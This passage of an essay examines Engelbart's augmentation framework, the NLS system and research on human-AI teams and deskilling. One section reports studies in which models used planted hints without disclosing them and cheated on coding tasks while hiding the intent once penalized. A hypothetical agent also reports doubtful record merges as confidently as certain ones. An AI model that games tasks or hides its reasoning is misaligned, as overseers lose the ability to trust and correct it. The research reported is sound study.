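| Mouse | 2.20 seconds | 1.29 seconds |
| Joystick | 2.19 seconds | 1.58 seconds |
| Step keys | 3.03 seconds | 2.27 seconds |
| Text keys | 3.86 seconds | 2.09 seconds |

At first the students were equally fast with the mouse and the joystick, but practice helped them more with the mouse. The text keys were the slowest device at first and overtook the step keys after roughly 400 selections. The text keys took longer to learn because they offered up to 26 ways of reaching a target. The crossing point is approximate because the curve for the step keys fits the data poorly, but a test that ended after 200 selections would have shown the step keys to be faster.

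Card and colleagues estimated that an ideal device would be at most about 5% faster than the mouse, even for a small and distant target. If they were right, the mouse was already close to its limit as an artifact, and any large further gain would have to come from better commands and methods, such as ones that require less pointing.

### Five keys and five hours

The keyset took more practice than the mouse. Its five keys stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and pressing them in combinations, or chords, gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 signals. The letters A to Z are numbered 1 to 26. To delete a word, a user entered "DW". D, the fourth letter, takes only the key for 4, and W, the 23rd, takes four keys together (16 + 4 + 2 + 1). The user then pointed at the word with the mouse and confirmed the command.

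With one hand on the keyset and the other on the mouse, a user could give commands without looking away from the screen. To enter more than about ten characters of text, people tended to go back to the keyboard, which was faster for ordinary typing.

Engelbart and English estimated that about five hours of practice made the keyset worth using. If it then saves one second per command, someone who gives 600 commands a day recovers those 18,000 seconds in 30 working days, while someone who gives ten a day needs 1,800 working days, or about seven years.

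Engelbart had considered training from the beginning. MouseSite lists a 1961 proposal for equipment that would guide a learner's movements by touch, which he wanted to try on simple keyboards. When the group later tested computer-aided training with the keyset, people learned it so easily by any method that the experiment revealed little about training. The keyset therefore probably failed to spread more because people were unwilling to practice before they felt any benefit than because it was hard to learn. Engelbart was more patient than most. In a 1984 message republished in *Doug Engelbart Discusses Mouse Alternatives*, he wrote that a foot-operated mouse had given him poor control and leg cramps, but he assumed these problems could be overcome.

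By 1973, Engelbart believed that designers often wrongly emphasized making systems easy to learn. For commands that people use constantly, he argued, the gain in efficiency justifies the extra training, even if the commands are so abbreviated that they are hard to remember. He expected serious knowledge workers to put considerable effort into learning special languages for working with computers. He pointed out that nobody expects to drive a car without learning to operate it and studying the rules of the road.

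People learn to drive because they want to travel, and the law makes them pass a test. An office worker in 1973 had less reason to learn a new system, because they could already write a letter on a typewriter. Grudin (2005) observes in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction* that early work on interfaces concerned people such as pilots and assembly line workers, who had no choice about using a system. Their employers could train them. Someone free to refuse may give up in the first half hour, even if they would have gained a lot by the second month.

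Larry Tesler, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) on a team whose members had mostly come from Engelbart's group, made a related criticism of NLS. He thought it suited its regular users, who wrote technical specifications and program code, but doubted that the public would accept it for letters and memos. One reason was its many modes, which changed what a key did. Pressing D might type the letter or begin a deletion, depending on what the user had just done.

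Tesler started from what newcomers expected. According to *1973 User Study Notes*, he and two visiting researchers ran a "blank screen study" in May 1973 to find out what a person called Sylvia considered natural. In August he ran another study with Bill Duvall, who had written a program containing only a subset of NLS.

Personal computers mostly followed Tesler's approach. They kept the mouse, dropped the keyset and put commands in menus, so people could recognize them instead of memorizing codes. This makes sense for anyone who uses a dozen programs occasionally and can't spend five hours learning each. Engelbart's argument is strongest for people who do the same kind of work all day. Many programs now accommodate both groups by letting users either choose "Copy" from a menu or press two keys. But a beginner who is happy with the menu has little reason to learn the keys, so this only partly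 addresses Engelbart's worry that people would settle for less than they could achieve.

### Why the group broke up

English and several other leading members of the group left for PARC in the 1970s. In his history of the group, Bardini attributes such departures partly to frustration and partly to a disagreement about the future of computing. Engelbart wanted teams to work on a shared, networked system, while many younger programmers wanted a computer for each person. Bardini also writes that several members' participation in Erhard Seminars Training (est), a controversial self-improvement program, hurt morale.

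Most of this concerns management and doesn't test the model. But Engelbart counted ways of working together among the methods his group was supposed to improve, so the group's breakup is some evidence against those methods.

The hardware caused other problems. NLS ran on a shared computer, which worked for a dozen colleagues but was less practical for users across a network. In 1971, NLS became the basis of an information service for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but the computer could handle only a few users at once. Meanwhile, smaller machines for individuals and single offices were replacing shared ones.

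The group's funding also declined after a key supporter left the US Defense Department's research agency in 1974. In 1977 SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and about 20 of the staff, including Engelbart, went with it. Tymshare renamed the system Augment. *Authorship Provisions in Augment* (Engelbart, 1984) describes it as a text processing system for many users on a network, with an interface designed to let its commands evolve. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. Executives at both firms expressed interest in Engelbart's research but never gave him the money or staff to continue it.

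More money and faster computers would have let more people use NLS, but wouldn't have made people outside Engelbart's group willing to learn it. The H-LAM/T model is incomplete here because it includes a person's training but doesn't explain why anyone would agree to be trained or who would pay for it. Engelbart's framework did allow designers to rule out long retraining when they decided what to treat as fixed. His own group didn't need to, because its members were paid to develop NLS and already understood it. Studying themselves let them improve the system quickly, but was unlikely to show them what would discourage other people from using it.

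A few outsiders adopted more than the mouse. NASA's Langley Research Center took first steps toward installing NLS in 1967, and the Information Sciences Institute in California made mice and keysets for it. But most people took up the mouse, on-screen editing and links without the keyset, the command codes or the habit of writing everything as a numbered outline. A supporter of the model can say that these users missed most of the benefit by adopting only some of the parts. Yet the mouse was useful to millions of people who had never heard of Engelbart's methods, so the parts of his system depend on one another less than he supposed.

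### Joe's figures

NLS offers a rough check on two of the claims Engelbart gave to Joe, his fictional expert. One is that 15 hours of training are enough. The other is that three augmented people working together are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the system (p. 106).

Five hours on the keyset would take a third of Joe's 15 hours, leaving ten to learn the commands, the viewing codes and the group's methods. That may be enough for basic competence. The fluency that Engelbart and English described in skilled users probably took much longer, though they did not report how long it took to learn the whole system.

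The tenfold gain is harder to assess because nobody appears to have given similar problems to teams with and without NLS and compared the results. The 1967 experiment measured selections that took about two seconds, and English, Engelbart and Berman wrote that the value of such devices depends on how much they improve higher-level work.

A fair comparison must also count training time. Suppose a team spends 15 hours learning the system and then finishes a 40-hour job in four. It has used 19 hours on its first job, so it is only about twice as fast as a team without the system. After ten such jobs it has used 55 hours instead of 400, and is about seven times as fast. Even if Joe's figure were right, someone who needed the system only once would get little of the gain.

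## What changes when the artifact can plan and decide

NLS carried out one command at a time, and its users decided what to do next. Engelbart expected later systems to help at many levels of the hierarchy (p. 46 of his 1962 report). He listed the roles a person plays in the system: policy maker, goal setter, performance supervisor, work scheduler, professional specialist, clerk, janitor, entrepreneur and "proprietor (or at least a major stockholder)" (p. 40). His fictional architect had already handed the clerk's job to a computer. Engelbart didn't say which other jobs computers might take over, but he expected the person to stay in charge. He wrote that much of the system's work puts the person where he can see what is going on and "point the direction to move next" (p. 47).

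AI agents (programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps) can schedule work, supervise other agents and choose the next step themselves. Engelbart's definitions allow an artifact to do all this, but he said little about how the person's role would change.

### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) had already proposed a close partnership in which a person would think with a computer as with a colleague. He expected it to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Engelbart set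 no such limit and expected the human system to keep improving until dozens of disciplines had nothing more to contribute (pp. 2–3).

Licklider based his division of labor partly on a 1957 record of his own working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he could have reached decisions almost seven times as fast (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). He therefore assigned the routine work to the computer and left people to form hypotheses, define criteria, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. People would also set the goals, "at least in the early years".

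Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. In some large control systems, people mainly did the work that had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

### What moves into the artifact

Machines now do some of the judging that Licklider reserved for people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes AI agents carrying out nearly every step of a review of experiments on people working with generative AI. The researchers wrote the criteria and the search plan. The agents screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, kept 2,403, and accepted 420 after looking for the full papers and assessing them. For every paper they accept, the agents also retrieve the papers it cites and the papers that cite it,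 so their selections determine where they search next. Engelbart counted selection among the executive processes, and here the agents make the individual selections, following a goal and rules set by people.

The researchers did correspondingly little supervision, checking a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check. If the agents misjudged 2% of the abstracts, about 310 in all, a random sample of 30 would include none of the misjudged ones about 55% of the time. An agent built on a different family of models checked further samples, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make similar errors.

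Engelbart held that executive processes embody all of the system's methodology. If so, an artifact that takes over those processes also takes over the methodology. The agents in AutoAnalysis follow a procedure that people wrote, but other agents write their own. Suppose a firm asks such an agent to remove duplicates from its customer records. The agent writes a program, invents a code for "same customer" and merges every pair of records that share a name and address. The manager receives the new list and doesn't learn that the program has merged the records of a father and son who live together.

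A pocket calculator also uses methods its owner has never learned, but unlike the agent's rule for merging customers, those methods don't involve choices the owner would care about. The agent's code and merging rule are part of the system's language and methodology, but no human has been trained in them, although the name H-LAM/T implies that one has.

The artifact also affects what its user learns. The manager learns how reliable the agent is mostly from the agent's own reports. If it describes doubtful merges as confidently as certain ones, the manager gets no practice in telling them apart.

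### Three ways to redraw the model

The simplest response is to keep the model unchanged and treat AI as an artifact. An explicit-artifact process can be as clever as its designers can make it, and because Engelbart credited intelligence to the whole system, nobody has to decide whether the machine thinks. People remain responsible for what they build and use. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work is summarized in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, argues that designers should aim for "supertools" with a high degree of both automation and human control. A digital camera, for example, adjusts light and focus automatically, but the photographer still controls the picture.

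The same review traces this view to Engelbart and the opposing idea of AI as a teammate to Licklider, but the two men differed less than this suggests. Licklider wanted a computer that resembled a colleague, but gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in judging relevance. Engelbart let Joe's computer briefly take the executive role. The camera is also an easy case, because a photographer can look at the picture and take another. Nobody can look over 15,495 screening decisions in the same way, so a person may be able to change the result without knowing that it needs changing.

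Another option is to add AI as a second thinking agent. *Synthetic Expertise* (Fulbright and Walters, 2022) does this. It keeps Engelbart's explicit-human, explicit-artifact and composite processes, but replaces the artifact with "cogs", artificial systems that do some of the thinking and work with people as peers. The best argument for this version is that working with an AI model takes knowledge that using a pencil does not. The person has to judge what the model knows, what it is trying to do and when it is likely to be wrong, as they would with a colleague.

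Fulbright and Walters describe six levels, from no augmentation (0) to a machine that needs no human thinking (5). At level 2 the machine recognizes patterns and the human makes all the high-level decisions. They add the human's cognitive work, *W*ₕ, to the machine's, *W*꜀, to get the total, and divide one by the other to get an "augmentation factor":

*A*⁺ = *W*꜀ / *W*ₕ

If an agent does 95 units of work and a person does five, the factor is 19. It is the same whether the person chose the goal or corrected the spelling, so it doesn't show who is directing the work. It also grows without limit as the human share approaches zero, which is when the word "augmentation" fits least. Fulbright and Walters recognize that the measure will make no sense once the human contributes nothing. In a companion paper, *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) called metrics of this kind "interesting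 conceptually but useless in a practical sense" because the underlying quantities are so hard to measure.

Fulbright proposed measuring results instead. In his case study, 46 students had ten minutes to suggest ways to stop broken clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. Some also received five or ten general hints, such as "use a disposable object". Fulbright wanted solutions that changed the target, such as by making it biodegradable. These made up 27% of the suggestions without hints, 40% with five and 47% with ten. He reported a 74% gain in "cognitive accuracy" and a 27% gain in "cognitive precision", but both figures describe the same change. The 20-point rise is 74% of the original 27%, and the matching fall in other solutions is 27% of the original 73%.

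The experiment also involved no AI. In *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles*, Fulbright (2023) explained that he left out a real system to isolate the effect of the information it would supply. In the paper's second study, about 75% of participants failed to solve a set of puzzles unaided, compared with 37% of those who received a rule for each puzzle and 25% of those who saw a completed example. Good hints clearly help, but Fulbright chose the hints for the first study to steer students toward the answers he wanted, whereas a person working with a real AI system has to judge which suggestions are good.

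The most radical option is to treat the human as one component of the machine's system, as in Licklider's humanly extended machines. In some warehouses, software plans the route and directs a worker to the next shelf. The worker's steps are sub-processes that the software calls as needed. An AI agent that runs a long job and stops only to have somebody approve a payment uses people in a similar way. This description has the advantage of not assuming that the person is at the top of the hierarchy just because they are human.

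This description can lead readers to overlook the managers who bought the software and chose its goals. Licklider observed that any man-made system is meant to help people, who may be outside it. The warehouse serves its owners and customers even if it doesn't help the worker understand anything better.

Which description fits depends on who starts each executive process and who can overrule it, and this can vary within one system. AutoAnalysis is an artifact to the researchers who wrote its rules. When its agents disagree about a paper, the researchers have to weigh the agents' judgments as they would a colleague's. The researchers would be components of the pipeline if it ran by itself and called them in only to settle such disagreements.

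### Whether the whole exceeds its parts

Engelbart compared the augmented person with an unaided one. This is the only useful comparison for a pencil, because a pencil can't write a memo alone. When an artifact can do the whole job, we can also ask whether the person and the machine do better together than the machine does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made both comparisons. They call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation", and an improvement on the better of the person alone and the AI alone "human–AI synergy". They combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI, and AutoAnalysis later combined results for generative AI. Both reviews use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual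 scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of human or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. People did better with AI than without it, as Engelbart expected, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative, although the same researchers conducted both. The intervals overlap, so the figures don't show the shortfall growing. The second comparison in the 2026 review also rests on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

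"The better of the two" is a demanding standard. Nobody may know in advance which is better, and chance errors in measurement make the higher scorer look stronger than it is. Suppose a person, an AI system and the pair all have a true accuracy of 70%. If an experiment measures the person at 68%, the AI at 72% and the pair at 70%, the pair will seem to do two points worse than the AI alone.

Measurement error can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the result depended strongly on who was better at the task. In the 2024 review, the human and AI together beat either alone when the human was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people saw an AI system's prediction before giving their own answer. The last row of the table below is a separate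 calculation of the share of cases in which at least one of the two would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| At least one right | 88% | 95% |

For the hotel reviews, either the person or the AI had the right answer 88% of the time, but together they got only 69% right. On the same assumption, and if people kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they chose correctly in about 60% of their disagreements. Always deferring to the AI would have made them right in 69% of those disagreements. With the birds, they chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the machine. If that is right, people who keep working this way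 will make the result worse than the AI's alone on more and more tasks as AI improves.

The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of humans and AI performed worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to perform better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* calls the creative results "unambiguously positive", but they come from only 34 effect sizes, and the range of −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero. The review also concludes that AI succeeds as a supertool and fails as a teammate, but the experiments didn't compare those designs. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision, which fits either description.

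Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, with a range too wide to show whether this helped (−0.42 to 0.87). In AutoAnalysis, studies that divided the labor had better results on both comparisons, but other features of those studies may explain this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what a joint scientific team should settle, including who is more competent at each task, when to collect independent judgments before anyone shares theirs, when to accept an AI recommendation automatically, and when a physical experiment should decide. These are questions of methodology that someone has to answer before the work starts.

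The experiments gave people little training either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, people completed 30 trials in one session, without practice and without learning which answers were correct. Researchers told participants how each case had turned out in only ten of the 74 papers. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in those ten (*g* = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without such feedback), but the evidence for a difference is tentative. Short trials may be a poor guide to how practiced users perform, as with the pointing devices that Engelbart's group tested.

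The reviews therefore mostly test what happens when people receive a new artifact and little else. Neither review covers tasks that a person can't do alone, and the comparison with the better of the person or the machine working alone also leaves out tasks that a machine can't do alone. A combination might help most with these excluded tasks. Both reviews also measure performance rather than understanding, so they could miss cases where the person comes to understand more even though the combination scores lower than the AI alone.

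### Explanations as views

A person may ask an AI system for its reasons to decide whether to trust its answer. A language model generates this explanation in much the same way as the answer, without the fixed translation rules that Engelbart assumed for views.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before responding. Developers treat this text as useful but incomplete evidence of what drives a model's behavior. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. The same year, researchers at OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning helped them catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when they penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

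An explanation can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an AI model recommends an electricity supplier and explains that its price is low and its service good. Both claims are true, but the model would have recommended whichever suitable supplier came first in the list. To discover this, the householder would have to reorder the list, ask again several times and see whether the recommendation follows the order, because the explanation doesn't reveal it. Comparing the display with the stored text is enough to check one of Engelbart's views, but checking an explanation like this one requires comparing it with how the model behaves when the circumstances change.

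A faithful explanation may still not help people decide when to rely on the machine. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, human-AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when people received explanations but never learned the correct answers (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it came from only 24 results and its range included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them may account for the result. AutoAnalysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone. The findings are compatible because explanations can help people do better than they would alone even if they still reject some of the machine's better answers.

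If explanations are useful because of feedback, their value depends on how soon people find out whether the machine was right. The householder can check the recommended supplier's price against the next bill, but a client who accepts an AI model's reasons for a roof design may not find out for years that the roof leaks.

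## Whether human skill and understanding follow the machines

Engelbart expected people to become more capable as their tools improved, and the formula for the gap between tools and working practices is based on the assumption that people always close part of it. But research on Go players, chess grandmasters, doctors, programmers and school students suggests that people's own skill can grow or shrink once they have a stronger machine.

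### Learning from a stronger player

Professional Go players compete without a computer's help, so their moves show their own skill. Machines also overtook them at a clear moment, in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Other superhuman programs followed within two years.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the one it would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in the chance of winning, so if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose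 sharply after 2016.

The researchers also recorded the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their database. This move tended to come later as the database grew, but after 2016 players began to depart from known games sooner. Before the superhuman programs appeared, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterward, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, reducing the difference to 0.09.

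Memorizing the programs' moves is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game. But players may study with other programs, so they could still have memorized some moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen.

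In the model's terms, the artifact improved and so did the skill of the human working without it. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, because every professional lived through 2016. The sudden change after a long flat period makes a coincidence less likely, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play. They also didn't observe how players trained, so they couldn't tell whether new methods of study mattered as much as the programs.

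Go players had to work out a program's ideas from its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that accompanied particular plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI program could learn to use. Nobody had words for these concepts, or symbols in Engelbart's terms, so the researchers taught them with puzzles.

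Their students were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. The percentages that the researchers report correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
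|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The researchers describe no control group that solved both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned what sort of move the researchers were looking for. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

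In one puzzle, AlphaZero placed a bishop where it would provoke a pawn to advance, which weakened the defenses around the opposing king. The grandmaster had put the bishop on a more natural square but saw the point after being shown AlphaZero's calculations. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward. Another concept was giving up a pawn for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a new puzzle afterward, and Schut and colleagues concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

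Even if the gains are real, they fall far short of a full understanding of AlphaZero. The researchers selected concepts partly because they were teachable, and chose positions that displayed them well. In an ordinary game, nobody tells a player which concept applies. The grandmasters also didn't learn how AlphaZero weighs one concept against another, so they could have mastered every lesson and still been unable to predict its next move. Engelbart counted the concepts a person thinks with as part of language, and the experiment gives tentative evidence, from four exceptional players and a few concepts, that an artifact can add to them.

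### A better way of working

In a 2010 essay, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament in which players could team up with other people and with computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered, each with several computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to examine positions in depth. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine alone, and even strong players with a machine and a worse process.

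This result is an unusually direct illustration of methodology in Engelbart's sense, because the losing teams included better players and more powerful artifacts. But it comes from a single tournament in which the teams formed themselves, and luck plays a part in any competition. Nobody tested how much the amateurs' process would have helped the grandmasters.

A person may no longer add much to a chess program's play. The best programs are rated roughly 700 points or more above the best humans. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points lower should score 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 2% of the available points. Human and computer ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is only approximate, but a person who overrules a modern program's choice of move will usually be wrong. A person may still help by choosing which lines the program analyzes longer, or by steering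 the game toward positions that are difficult for the opponent.

Correspondence chess provides some evidence, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use programs. At the top level, nearly all games now end in draws. This suggests that people have few chances to make a difference, but it doesn't prove that they add nothing, since two nearly perfect players would also draw most of their games. A better test would pit people using programs against the same programs playing alone, with equal hardware and time. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for this kind of comparison in other fields and found that most experiments lacked it.

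The process that won in 2005 may therefore have lost most of its value as the machines improved. If so, a good method gives only a temporary advantage, and people have to keep developing new ones as their tools change.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Chess players have good reason to practice, but someone who supervises an automated chemical plant may have few chances to. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the part left to people harder.

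Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. The plant is then behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But skills decline without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only watched for months may therefore be out of practice when they have to take over.

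Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If designers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions.

The first generation of supervisors may cope because they ran the plant by hand before the machines arrived, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator.

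Bainbridge's argument adds to Engelbart's model the idea that people get much of their training from the work itself. When an artifact takes over a step, the person loses the practice it gave them, and somebody has to replace that practice deliberately.

Bainbridge reasoned from research on industrial operators and didn't run an experiment of her own. She predicted that experienced people would lose skills they stopped using and that newcomers would fail to acquire them. The evidence for the two predictions comes from different kinds of work.

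### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it:

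| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Comparing only the last two rows would miss this drop and suggest that AI helped doctors find more adenomas. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI if the doctors working without it had already come to rely on it.

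The study tests whether a new artifact weakens skills that a person already has. Its main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. A heavier workload could explain why both later rates were below the original. Differences between patients could also explain the fall, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

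The rate also fell much more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% was small enough to be chance. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a lower one in the next, whatever happens in between. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same. These are too rare for the study to rule out that doctors missed more of them, but it gives no sign that they did.

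Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. If so, they may have kept the ability to recognize an adenoma but looked less carefully. That would be a change in methodology, and it should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

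*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, however, detection without AI continued to improve over three years, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary on the study. The commentary also notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, possibly because the markers on the screen draw attention to tiny, harmless growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while their attention to what matters got worse.

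### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

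InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

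The difference was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they supervise code written by AI. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for participants who had it. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned by resolving them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with AI by how they had used it:

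| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
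| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The people who learned least didn't save time overall, taking about 24 minutes on average compared with 23 for the others. Only the four who handed over everything from the start were noticeably faster.

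The table suggests that the method mattered more than the tool, but the participants chose their own methods, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Two people are also far too few to establish that asking questions afterward leads to a score of 86%. The randomized comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence. It shows that giving people this assistant and telling them to finish quickly reduced what they learned in about an hour, as measured immediately afterward. The participants also did not need to know Trio for their jobs.

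In Engelbart's terms, the artifact completed the task but interfered with training. Shen and Tamkin didn't test newer agents, but expect them to interfere more. Their reason is that an agent can do a whole job from one instruction, while a programmer who chats with an assistant still has to work out what to ask.

### One model, two tutors

To learn whether the method makes a difference, researchers have to assign it instead of letting people choose. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues came close to this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practiced mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, a version of the same model that gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according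 to Knowledge at Wharton. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Compared with the control group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the control group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, a 17% reduction would have brought the GPT Base group down to about 50.

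Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". According to PsyPost, most asked for the answer and copied it, although it was correct only 51% of the time. They could have asked for a hint instead. GPT Tutor built that method into the tool, so part of the methodology came with the artifact and students didn't have to choose it.

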